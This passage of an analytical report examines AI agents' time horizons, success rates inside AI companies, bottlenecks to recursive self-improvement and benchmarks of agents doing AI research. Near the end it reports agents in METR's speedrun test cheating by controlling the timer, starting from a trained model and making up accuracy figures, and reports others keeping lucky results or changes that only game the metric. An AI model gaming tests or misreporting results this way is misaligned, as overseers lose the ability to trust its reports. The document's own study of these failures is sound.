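Anthropic reports a much higher rate on what should be harder work. In May 2026, Claude Code succeeded in 76% of employees' sessions on the most open-ended tasks, which have no clear specification and leave the engineer unsure what the answer will look like. That was up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude found the responsible setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates the same work would take a person two to three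 days.

A Claude model judged these sessions, counting each as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. Users could presumably still give further instructions or answer questions, so the 76% isn't strictly an unattended rate. Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are rather than by length, and an open-ended problem can take ten minutes. So the 76% doesn't show that Claude is better than OpenAI's agents, which completed 35% to 46% of tasks lasting a few hours.

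In a larger study of outside users, the success rate depended heavily on how success was defined. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used models to classify about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. "Verified success" required a judgment that the user had achieved their goal, plus hard evidence such as passing tests or saved code. Among sessions by people with at least intermediate knowledge of the subject, 28% to 33% met that standard, and 91% to 92% had at least partial success. Many of the sessions in between may have ended well but left no hard evidence, so the true success rate could be anywhere between those two sets of figures.

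The study also found that Claude took about ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command, in response to each human message. A typical session had about four rounds of message and response. A few messages led to more than 100 actions. For comparison, the median run in the SWE-Marathon benchmark took 2,347 steps.

The figure of ten actions per message reflects how people use the agent, which may be able to do far more. People who seemed to know their subject well got 12 actions per message, while novices got five. The average rose to 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. The study also left out non-interactive use, in which programs start the agent and no person converses with it. Anthropic calls this a substantial share of activity, and it probably includes many of the longest unattended runs.

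OpenAI's product data have a similar limit because they count requests, not completed tasks. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, more than 70% of Codex users in May 2026 asked for at least one task that would take a person over an hour. This shows that people trust agents with longer jobs.

Anthropic also reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) explains that leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that Anthropic weights tasks by the human time they involve. The 26% is a share of all the work, including work that nobody gave to Claude, so it is not a success rate. It could rise because employees delegated more, even if Claude succeeded no more often.

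### Nine minutes at Google, 16 at OpenAI

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses company records to argue that benchmark charts badly overstate what agents can do in real work. He looks for the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. At Google it is about nine minutes, according to a chart Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. At OpenAI it is about 16 minutes. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the tools agents use. He uses little data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published comparable detail.

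Benchmark-based estimates of the 80% horizon are nearly nine hours, or 33 times OpenAI's figure, and a little over six hours, or 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

Naam's figure of 16 minutes is a plausible reading of OpenAI's data. Applying METR's formula to the two October success rates gives a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, if each band is represented by its middle value (about 2.8 hours for the first and 5.7 for the second). The exact match is partly luck, because Naam's figure includes an upward adjustment and this calculation doesn't.

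By the same calculation, agents have about a 17% chance of finishing a task of 24 hours, or three working days, without intervention. That figure is compatible with OpenAI's claim to have a "research intern" only because the intern works under human direction.

### How much of the gap is a difference in measurement?

Part of the gap comes from Naam's nine-hour figure, which is estimated from scores on a capability index. METR has more recently measured a 50% horizon of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra. If Astra's success rate falls with task length as steeply as Claude Opus 4.6's does, its 80% horizon would be an eighth of that, or about five hours. Using five hours instead of nine reduces the gap at OpenAI from a factor of 33 to about 19. The October success rates also cover all the models that researchers used, some of which were probably weaker than Astra.

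A larger part may come from differences in what "human time" means. METR times capable people who are new to the task. OpenAI describes its estimate as the time a human would take, and a classifier reading a researcher's session may base that estimate on someone who already knows the code. Naam acknowledges that experts could be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. On METR's own handful of repository issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and the contractors' times better predicted how often agents succeeded.

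Suppose a repair takes an OpenAI engineer 16 minutes and would take a newcomer 160 minutes. An agent that completes such repairs 80% of the time has an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes if the horizon is based on the engineer's time, and 160 minutes if it is based on the newcomer's.

If OpenAI's times are for insiders, METR's factor of 5 to 18 reduces the 19-fold gap to between about fourfold and almost none. If the classifier estimated times for outsiders, the 19-fold gap remains. Timing both newcomers and the original researchers on a sample of the delegated tasks would show which assumption is closer.

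Ambiguous and impossible requests shorten an 80% horizon much more than a 50% horizon. If 10% of requests were impossible to satisfy, an agent would have to succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve, with the same slope, that would shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.8 and the 50% horizon by a factor of 1.4. If 20% of requests were impossible, no agent could exceed 80% at any task length. Naam has already allowed for such requests at OpenAI, so they shouldn't be subtracted from that gap again. He mentions no such allowance for Google, which may be one reason Google's figure is lower.

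Classifier errors affect the 80% figure in a similar way. If the classifier labelled 10% of successes as failures and 10% of failures as successes, a measured success rate of 80% would correspond to a true rate of 87.5%. The true 80% horizon would then be 2.3 times as long as the measured one, while the measured 50% horizon would be correct. If the classifier mistakes some three-hour jobs for 15-minute ones, failures on those jobs also lower the measured success rate in the short band.

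Classifiers can also count failures as successes. TechRadar reports that work by OpenAI's agents can look finished but contain mistakes that need substantial correction. If a researcher found such a mistake days later, the session might still be recorded as a success. Then the true 80% horizon would be even shorter than Naam's estimate, and the gap would be wider. The size of the net error is unknown. Asking researchers later whether they had used the result would give better evidence.

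Interventions can make agents look worse than they are, a problem benchmarks avoid because nobody can step in during a run. A researcher who sees an agent heading the wrong way will usually send a message, and the task then no longer counts as completed without help, even if the agent would have corrected itself. In October, agents completed 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. If they completed another 35% with help, and half of those would have succeeded without it, the true unattended rate would be about 52%, and the horizons would be about three times as long.

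The published rates cover only the jobs that people chose to delegate, so they can't show how agents would do on all the work in the company. Those choices could move the rates either way. Researchers might delegate the tedious jobs that agents handle well and keep the delicate ones, which would raise the rates. Or they might do quick, easy repairs themselves and delegate a short job only when it looks awkward, which would lower them.

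### What remains of the gap

Together, these differences could account for the whole gap, but the evidence doesn't show that they do. The factors for interventions and classifier errors come from invented rates, and the evidence on experts and newcomers comes from a few issues in one code repository.

At least one cause reflects a real weakness in the agents. People who have to use the code apply a stricter standard than passing tests. In METR's March study of older models, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. If a stricter standard cuts an agent's success rate from 80% to 40% on tasks of a given length, the agent's horizon becomes about 15 times shorter under METR's formula. The stricter standard alone could therefore account for most of the 19-fold gap at OpenAI.

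This supports Naam's advice to use data from real work where they exist. A manager at an AI company should expect an agent working alone to finish an engineer's half-day task closer to 40% of the time than the roughly 80% that a 40-hour horizon implies. Naam's claim that the benchmark charts are "wrong" is too strong. METR's charts measure success on a defined set of tasks. The short horizon inside OpenAI shows that people shouldn't read them as forecasts of unattended work in a company, but it doesn't show that the measurements were mistaken.

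### Is the gap growing?

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because by his reading OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If experts are always ten times as fast as newcomers, that could explain a constant gap but not a growing one.

OpenAI's published rates for March and October allow a rough check, using the same formula as before.

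| Success without intervention | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the growth is substantial even without a formula. The 80% horizon hardly moved, as Naam found, but the 80% figures are extrapolated to tasks much shorter than those in either band. If the March rate for the longer tasks had been 14% instead of 13%, the March 80% horizon would be 9 minutes instead of 13, and it would have grown by a factor of 1.9.

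If the difference between the two rows is real, uneven ability could explain it. Suppose agents can't do 30% of requests of any length, but keep getting better at the rest. Their 50% horizon would keep growing, but they would never reach 80% success overall, even on very short tasks. OpenAI's rates by category, which range from 25% to 79%, suggest a milder version of this. The same effect could occur if researchers began to delegate new kinds of work that agents weren't yet good at.

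OpenAI's security measures may also have slowed the growth. In July the company shut down the service that runs its training environments and then restored it with tighter restrictions. From 7 August, researchers could use Astra only in more secure environments. If those restrictions blocked tools that agents needed, or led researchers to use weaker models, they would have lowered success rates in the months that Naam compares.

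## Why finishing long tasks does not by itself show self-improvement

People who cite long tasks as evidence that AI is improving itself rely on five successive claims, and establishing one claim is not enough to establish the next.

| Claim | Further evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Agents finish long software tasks | Success rates on timed tasks, with cheating excluded |
| Those tasks include the ones AI R&D needs | Results on a fair sample of research work, including deciding what to try |
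| Research output rises | A comparison of what research teams produce with and without agents |
| Models improve faster | Faster progress than the company's people and chips would have produced anyway |
| The faster improvement feeds on itself | Signs that each generation of models speeds up the next, with people and chips held constant |

A time horizon of one working week supports only the claim that agents finish long software tasks. The other claims, including that AI is improving itself, depend on how companies do research, what slows that research, and how much each result contributes to the next model.

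### From software tasks to research output

METR's suite includes some AI research, but people chose the goal of every task. Researchers also have to decide what to try and which results to trust. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that its judgment about goals still has large gaps. So an agent that can finish a week-long software task might not be able to run a week-long research project.

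Anthropic argues that this weakness matters less than it seems. Major ideas, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at that kind of work. This plausibly describes how researchers spend their time, but it doesn't show how much of each new model's improvement comes from the few hours that call for good judgment. Tests on research tasks are a more direct way to find out, but their results so far are mixed.

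Agents may also add less to research than the volume of their work suggests. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic cites the fixes as work that nobody would otherwise have done, so they didn't save anyone four years. Counting them as four extra years of research would greatly overstate how much sooner the next model will arrive.

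### How bottlenecks limit the gain

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and agents make 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8, the other 20 stay as they were, and the project takes 28 days. It goes 3.6 times as fast as before, although most of the work goes ten times as fast. The general formula, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law, is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

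Here f is the share of the work that agents accelerate, and s is how many times faster they make it. If coding is 30% of the work and becomes instantaneous, f/s is zero and the overall speed-up is 1/0.7, or 1.4. In the 100-day project, making the 80 days of work instantaneous would raise the speed-up only from 3.6 to 5. Making agents faster therefore adds less and less to the overall speed-up unless they also take on more of the work.

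A longer time horizon may increase f, because researchers can delegate jobs that used to be too long for an agent. But the horizon doesn't measure f, which depends on how researchers spend their time.

The formula assumes that the rest of the work takes as long as before, but a shortage of computing power can make it take longer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and the final training of its models only 10%. If a team's chips can run ten experiments a week and agents start writing the code for 30, the team still gets ten results a week, and the other experiments wait. The team gains only if it can pick the ten most useful experiments to run.

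Nobody knows how far extra thinking can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite one inconclusive attempt to estimate this from changes in relative prices. As an inexpensive alternative, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

New ideas may also become harder to find. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites research by Bloom and colleagues, who found research effort rising and research productivity falling across a range of industries. Suppose each improvement to a training method takes 20% more work than the last, and agents make a team 3.6 times as fast. The team makes its next improvement much sooner, but progress then slows. The seventh improvement with agents needs about 3.6 times as much work (1.2^7) as the last one without them, so it takes just as long.

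Progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find. *From Grind to Grasp* gives two reasons: more contributors can work in parallel, and shared methods and results reduce how much work each has to repeat. Agents could help with both, because a company can run many copies that read the same notes.

Companies can also loosen the limit by reorganising their work. Suppose 10 of the 20 remaining days in the example go to reviewing code, and agents take over the reviewing and do it five times faster. The project then takes 20 days, and the speed-up rises from 3.6 to 5. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as quickly as Claude writes it. Claude already checks proposed changes at Anthropic, which estimates that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website and missed the rest.

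A shortage of chips might also lead people or agents to find methods that need less computing power. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies have had little reason to develop methods for small training runs while their computing power has kept growing.

### From research output to better models

Models improve partly because of research and partly because companies train them with more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues measure the contribution of research as algorithmic efficiency, which rises when it takes less computing power to train a model of a given ability. By one measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2's performance fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

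In their calculation, algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and each doubling of it adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that doubling the computing power used for training adds the same amount, and they cite an estimate that this computing power has grown four- to fivefold a year.

Together, these figures imply that models gain about 17 points a year, about 7 from better algorithms and 10 from more compute. If agents doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the gain would rise to about 24 points a year, only 40% faster. To double the overall pace, algorithms would have to improve about 3.4 times as fast as they do now. These numbers are rough because public data on training compute since 2024 are poor.

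The benefit of better algorithms may also depend on having more chips. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs. If that continues, a company whose agents find many new methods might have to wait for more computing power before it can benefit from them.

### When progress feeds on itself

A company that doubles its pace once and stays there is improving faster, but its improvement isn't feeding on itself. Cunningham and colleagues ask a stricter question: would progress keep accelerating if the numbers of researchers and chips stopped growing? Better algorithms produce more capable models, which do more research, which finds better algorithms. Progress compounds if each improvement adds more to research than ideas becoming harder to find takes away. The condition is:

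r × u × c > 1

Here c is how much a model's capability rises when algorithms improve, u is how much research effort rises when capability does, and r is how much further algorithms improve in response to that effort. If the product of the three is below 1, progress slows unless the company adds people or chips. If it is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. They set c at 6.5 index points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, or 4.5 points per doubling. For progress to compound, u must exceed 1/6.5, meaning each additional index point must raise research effort by more than about 15%. With r at 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep the same pace, so the 4.5 points gained from a doubling must at least double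 research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence for u, so they made a rough estimate from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift from Claude Mythos Preview. If research effort grew fourfold over 16 points, each point added about 9%. A doubling of efficiency would then raise research effort by about 48%, and r × u × c would be about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself.

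Some of their assumptions probably make the feedback look stronger than it was. Staff estimated their own uplift at fourfold, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. The uplift also applies only to people's work, and research depends on chips too, so total research effort must have grown less.

Averaging over all 16 points has the opposite effect, because recent capability gains have probably helped researchers more than earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last ten points, each of those points added about 15%, which is right at the threshold.

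The value of r matters just as much. The threshold changes a great deal under growth rates other than those Cunningham and colleagues used.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times (used in the paper) | 3 times (used in the paper) | 15% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 3 times | 5 times | 23% |

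Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate of tenfold growth in efficiency but don't use it. If it were right, the 9% estimate would already be above the threshold. But tenfold growth fits the index badly, because combined with the growth in training compute it implies a gain of about 25 points a year, and Anthropic's models took more than a year to gain 16. The fivefold figure for growth in research effort is invented, but effort may well be growing faster than threefold now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

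The feedback was probably below the threshold in mid-2026 but getting stronger. METR (2026), which shares two authors with the paper, calls the calibration "very loose" and cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. The calculation also leaves out the effect of revenue. If better models earn the company more and it spends the money on chips, progress can compound even when the research feedback is too weak to sustain it alone.

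Anthropic argues that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never becomes good at choosing research directions. People would spend most of their time on the few percent of the work that sets direction, and Claude would do the rest. If setting direction were 5% of the work, the bottleneck formula would allow a speed-up of at most 20 times. That would be an enormous change, but compounding progress would have to continue past any fixed speed-up. To show compounding, Anthropic would also need evidence that the loop is strong enough to outweigh scarce chips and ideas getting harder to find.

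Full automation would not guarantee compounding progress either. Under the condition above, a company could automate all of its research and still see progress slow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough. This contrasts with the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

An acceleration could also start and then fade. A kernel, a small program that does one kind of calculation on a chip, can at most double in speed if it already runs at half the chip's limit. If agents improve only the parts of training that are easy to test, the other parts will eventually account for most of the cost of training. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. Such agents contribute to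 research on their own, but they may quickly run out of easy improvements, as the robot may run out of low-hanging apples.

### Each can happen without the other

Time horizons can grow with little help from AI. Between March 2023 and February 2025, the best horizon rose from about 4 minutes to about an hour. Until the end of that period, Claude was writing only a few percent of the code that Anthropic added to its products and research systems. Human ideas and more computing power probably account for most of the growth. Horizons have doubled faster since then, while agents have taken on more of the research. Self-improvement would produce this pattern, but companies were also buying more chips, so the timing doesn't establish the cause.

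AI can also improve AI without doing any long tasks. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent that made training Google's Gemini models slightly cheaper. The accompanying white paper, also titled *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), explains how the agent works. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts the agent may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that scores any version of the program. The agent shows Gemini models earlier versions with their scores, and a model proposes an edit. The evaluator then runs and scores the new version, and a database stores the result for later rounds.

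A search can involve thousands of proposals and run for days, but no model has to follow a plan for that long, because the database stores progress and the evaluator catches mistakes. The method depends on the evaluator, so it works only for problems where a program can score the answer.

In one search, AlphaEvolve made a kernel used in training Gemini 23% faster, which reduced total training time by 1%. The bottleneck formula implies that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a 1% saving is worth about three days of ordinary progress. Google DeepMind also reports that optimising a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

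This is self-improvement, because Gemini models helped make the training of Gemini models cheaper. Novikov and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve works better with stronger models, so each improvement to Gemini can help produce the next. But a 1% saving adds almost nothing to the next round, which is far too little for the gains to compound by themselves.

Other agents have improved themselves without any change to the underlying model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with a simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive. That agent read the records of its own benchmark runs, proposed a new feature, and added it to its scaffold. The system then tested the new agent and kept it in the archive if it could still edit code.

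Over these rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and ways of handling long contexts. The system also did better than a version in which the original agent wrote all the changes, which suggests that the improved agents were better at making improvements. *From Grind to Grasp* uses the term recursive gain for cases like this, where a system helps to build a new version of itself and that version needs less effort to achieve the next improvement of similar size.

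The agents could not change the model that powered them or the procedure that chose which agent to modify. Zhang and colleagues left the training of new models for later work because it takes so much computing power. All the gains therefore came from making better use of existing models, and such gains probably run out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues more broadly that changing one component doesn't necessarily improve a system's general research ability.

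*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) surveys later work of this kind, including an agent that rewrites its own tools while solving a task. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which the survey covers, reports a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for self-improvement, estimated from the scores of the agent's descendants. This is another problem with inferring self-improvement from coding ability, because the best coder in the archive may not be the best starting point for further improvements. Similarly, the model with the longest horizon may not contribute most to the next generation.

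### Why forecasters still use the horizon

The best argument for a connection is that automating research requires agents that can work reliably for long periods. A research project takes weeks or months, and an agent that usually fails at week-long jobs can't run one alone. The AI Futures Project therefore uses time horizons to forecast when AI will automate coding. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists a simplified version of the project's model, which a METR researcher uses to forecast near-full automation of AI R&D.

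A forecast like this requires guessing how long the horizon must be before agents can replace programmers. If the trend holds, even a bad guess changes the date only moderately. GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is perhaps five hours, and METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months. If replacing programmers takes an 80% horizon of 160 hours, or one working month, agents would reach it after five doublings, in a year and a half. If it takes ten times that, they would reach it one year later. The 19-fold gap between benchmark results and OpenAI's internal records would delay the date by about 15 months, provided that horizons on real work grow as fast as those on benchmarks.

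By the bottleneck formula, the speedup in research from automating coding depends on coding's share of the work, not on when coding is automated or how long a task agents can finish. Forecasters also need separate estimates for experiments, research judgment and the supply of chips.

A time horizon can therefore be a leading indicator of self-improvement, but it does not measure it. As horizons rise, companies will probably delegate more research to agents, which is a good reason to start tracking research output and the pace of model progress directly. The indicator can be late, because agents with short horizons can already speed up work that a program can score, or early, because agents with very long horizons might spend much of their time waiting for chips.

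## Testing agents on AI research

Agents already do better than people at some AI research tasks where the goal is to improve a number that a program can calculate, such as the time it takes to train a model. They have done less well at designing a whole study or deciding which questions deserve one.

### Improving a score

METR's time horizon suite includes RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning problems from 2024. Agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones (METR, July 2026), so people gained more from extra time and money. Claude Opus 4.6 later succeeded on RE-Bench, but the pass mark reflects only about a day's work, so the result doesn't show how an agent would compare with someone who had a month.

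In Anthropic's standard test, Claude tries to speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast, and calls Claude "superhuman" at this part of research.

Mythos Preview's 52-fold speed-up is 13 times the human figure of 4-fold, but this does not mean the model is 13 times as good as a researcher, because successive speed-ups multiply. A 4-fold gain is two doublings, and a 52-fold gain is a little under six. The human figure also covers at most a day's work, and a researcher with more time would presumably get further.

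The size of the gain depends on how slow the code was at the start. If somebody had already made the code 20 times as fast before Claude began, the same final version would be a speed-up of only 2.6 times. A company's training code has already had years of optimisation, so a large gain on unoptimised code is weak evidence of how much an agent could speed it up.

### What people charge for a 1% speed-up

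In its July note, METR tests agents on code that people have already optimised. It uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time. Every entry runs on the same eight chips, but contestants can change almost anything about the training method. Since May 2024, they have set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

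In an April note, METR (2026) argued that such contests are especially useful because their long history gives a rough idea of how much human effort the progress required. The speedrun is also somewhat relevant to larger models, because contestants first developed Muon for it, a method for adjusting a model during training that is now widely used elsewhere. But the contest's model is far smaller than any leading company's.

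METR uses this contest to calculate an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is a better buy than the person only when the budget is smaller than that.

To estimate the cost of human labor, METR interviewed two prolific contestants about six of their records. These took 142 hours in total, mostly spent on ideas that failed, and reduced training time by 9.8%, which is a little over 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort from the code behind the records. The model's estimate was about 10 hours for each 1%, but it had been too low on the six records from the interviews, so METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58. METR settled on 16 hours for each 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, and rounded this to $2,500.

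That figure is probably too low, because METR left out about 500 hours that one of the two contestants reported spending over the year on thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average. METR also left out the contestants' spending on chips, but that matters less because each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 in total on their records.

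### Where agents stop being the better buy

METR then ran agents built on six models, giving each agent a budget of up to $10,000 to cover both the model and the chips. Each agent started from record 78, which people had set in March 2026 with a training time of 85.56 seconds. It could run experiments on 32 chips and check its training time an unlimited number of times.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR timed their solutions again. Training times vary slightly from run to run, and these agents had kept their luckiest results. Both therefore had an expenditure horizon of $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest.

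If human work costs $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, a person would achieve about 1.3% for $3,300, which is what Opus 4.8 achieved for the same amount. For the full $10,000 budget, people would have achieved about 4%, but the agent's final solution was only about 1.5% faster than the starting point, a saving of little more than a second. The agent was therefore worth using at first, but not for the whole budget.

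A company saves the most by switching from the agent to people as soon as another dollar spent on the agent would buy less progress than a dollar spent on people. This happens before the break-even point, where the agent has cost as much as the people it replaced.

The break-even budget depends heavily on the assumed cost of human labor. METR repeated the calculation with a lower and a higher figure for that cost. Dividing each budget by the cost of a 1% speed-up gives the speed-up at break-even.

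| Assumed human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8 budget | Opus 4.8 speed-up | GPT-5.5 budget | GPT-5.5 speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

METR argues that the speed-up should be less sensitive to this assumption than the budget is. This holds in the two lower rows, where the budget rises about fourfold and the speed-up hardly changes, but not in the top row, where human labor is assumed to cost so little that agents are worth only about a hundred dollars. Since METR probably underestimated the human cost, the lower rows are the better guide.

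Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its agents ran them inefficiently. But the agents' progress had slowed so much that a larger budget added little, so making the experiments cheaper would have limited benefit.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test the newer models Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. It also reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 needs 26% fewer computing steps on average to match its predecessor. By METR's reasoning, a saving of that size would barely change the result. To change it much, a newer model would have to find better improvements. It may well do so, since the older models in the test found none and the newer ones found some.

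If agents became the better buy at every budget, they would no longer have an expenditure horizon. METR notes that if this happened throughout the research of leading AI companies, it would count as automated AI R&D by many definitions. Agents were far from being the better buy at every budget on the speedrun in July.

### Why METR started from a recent record

By METR's estimates, progress is much cheaper on code that nobody has optimised. Over roughly the first 18 records, each 1% improvement cost about $200 in labour, less than a tenth of the later price. Contestants at that stage mostly applied techniques that other researchers had already developed, and METR did not count those researchers' time. An agent that starts from slow code can also apply known techniques. This may explain part of the 52-fold speed-up on Anthropic's test. If so, the speed-up would reflect wide knowledge of existing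 methods more than an ability to find new ones.

An old starting point also lets models use answers from their training data. METR first started some agents from record 12, set in November 2024. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named a technique from record 14. METR did not use these runs as evidence. When it asked the models about records after number 78, none showed any knowledge of them.

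But starting agents from a recent record can make them look worse than they are. An AI had produced record 72, so agents starting from record 78 could not make that improvement again. If agents are good at finding only certain kinds of improvement, each one found leaves fewer for the next agent. The same limit explains why a company can't double its gain by running the same agent twice.

Anthropic's test therefore shows that Claude can quickly bring neglected code up to a high standard, which is useful to a company with a lot of such code. METR's test comes closer to showing whether agents can improve a method that experts are already working on. Neither test uses the training code of a leading model, where confirming a single improvement can cost millions of dollars in computing.

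### Faster, but not always better

METR asked the speedrun's maintainer to review the changes made by the two best agents. The maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Counting only the acceptable ideas, the speed-up was about 0.9% for Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for GPT-5.5.

Some of the ideas were good. GPT-5.5 found from its logs that the program was slow to load its training text, and rewrote the loading code. The maintainer called this the "coolest one" of the batch. Opus 4.8 got most of its gain by giving a larger share of the training steps to the final stage.

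The maintainer rejected changes that depended too closely on the required accuracy. One of Opus 4.8's changes continued training past the planned end and stopped as soon as the model reached that accuracy. One of GPT-5.5's changes stopped updating part of the model when the model had almost reached it. Both reduced the measured time but would be little use to someone training another model. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", whereas people more often contribute changes that also work elsewhere.

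In early versions of the test, METR also saw agents try to cheat outright by controlling the timer, starting with an already trained model, or making up the accuracy figure. METR then moved the timer and the accuracy calculation into files that agents could not edit. The maintainer's objection to the other changes is harder to enforce in code, because it depends on the purpose of the contest.

These agents worked alone, but researchers usually work with them. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of working time to speed up a script that gives a model further training. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group did in eight, so it was 1.8 times as fast. Newer models therefore seem to help more with this kind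 of optimisation, even when a person directs the work. Everyone had an AI model, so the pilot doesn't show how much faster either group was than people working without one.

### Running a whole study

Repeating a published study is one step beyond improving a score. In CORE-Bench, an agent gets the code and data behind a paper and must reproduce the results. Anthropic reports that the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. The agent still makes few decisions, because the question, the method and the expected results are already in the paper.

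In April 2026, Anthropic published a study in which Claude agents designed their own experiments. The agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another.

Anthropic scored the work on a scale from 0%, the weak supervisor's performance on its own, to 100%, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of that gap in around a week, and the agents recovered 97%. If the weak supervisor had 60% accuracy and the strong model 80%, for example, the humans would have brought accuracy to 64.6% and the agents to 79.4%.

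The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing. If the researchers each worked 40 hours, or 80 in total, the agents had ten times as long. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, the researchers' time would have cost $12,000, so the agents achieved much more for about 1.5 times the cost.

Anthropic gives two important caveats. First, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so the agents could keep testing ideas against a score, as in the speedrun. Second, the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The agents nearly reached the top of the scale without producing a method that clearly works on those models, which most need supervision.

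Two other studies from the summer of 2026 had opposite results. In July, Kirgis and colleagues reported giving agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers had mitigated all ten alignment failures they were given. An alignment failure is a case where a model behaves in ways its developers don't want.

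The difference probably comes more from the kind of task than from the agents' engineering skill. Someone who asks for a particular failure to be reduced has already decided what counts as progress, and an agent can check whether the failure has become rarer. An open research question leaves more to decide, including which experiment would answer it and whether the results support the conclusion, and an agent can't determine either just by getting its code to work.

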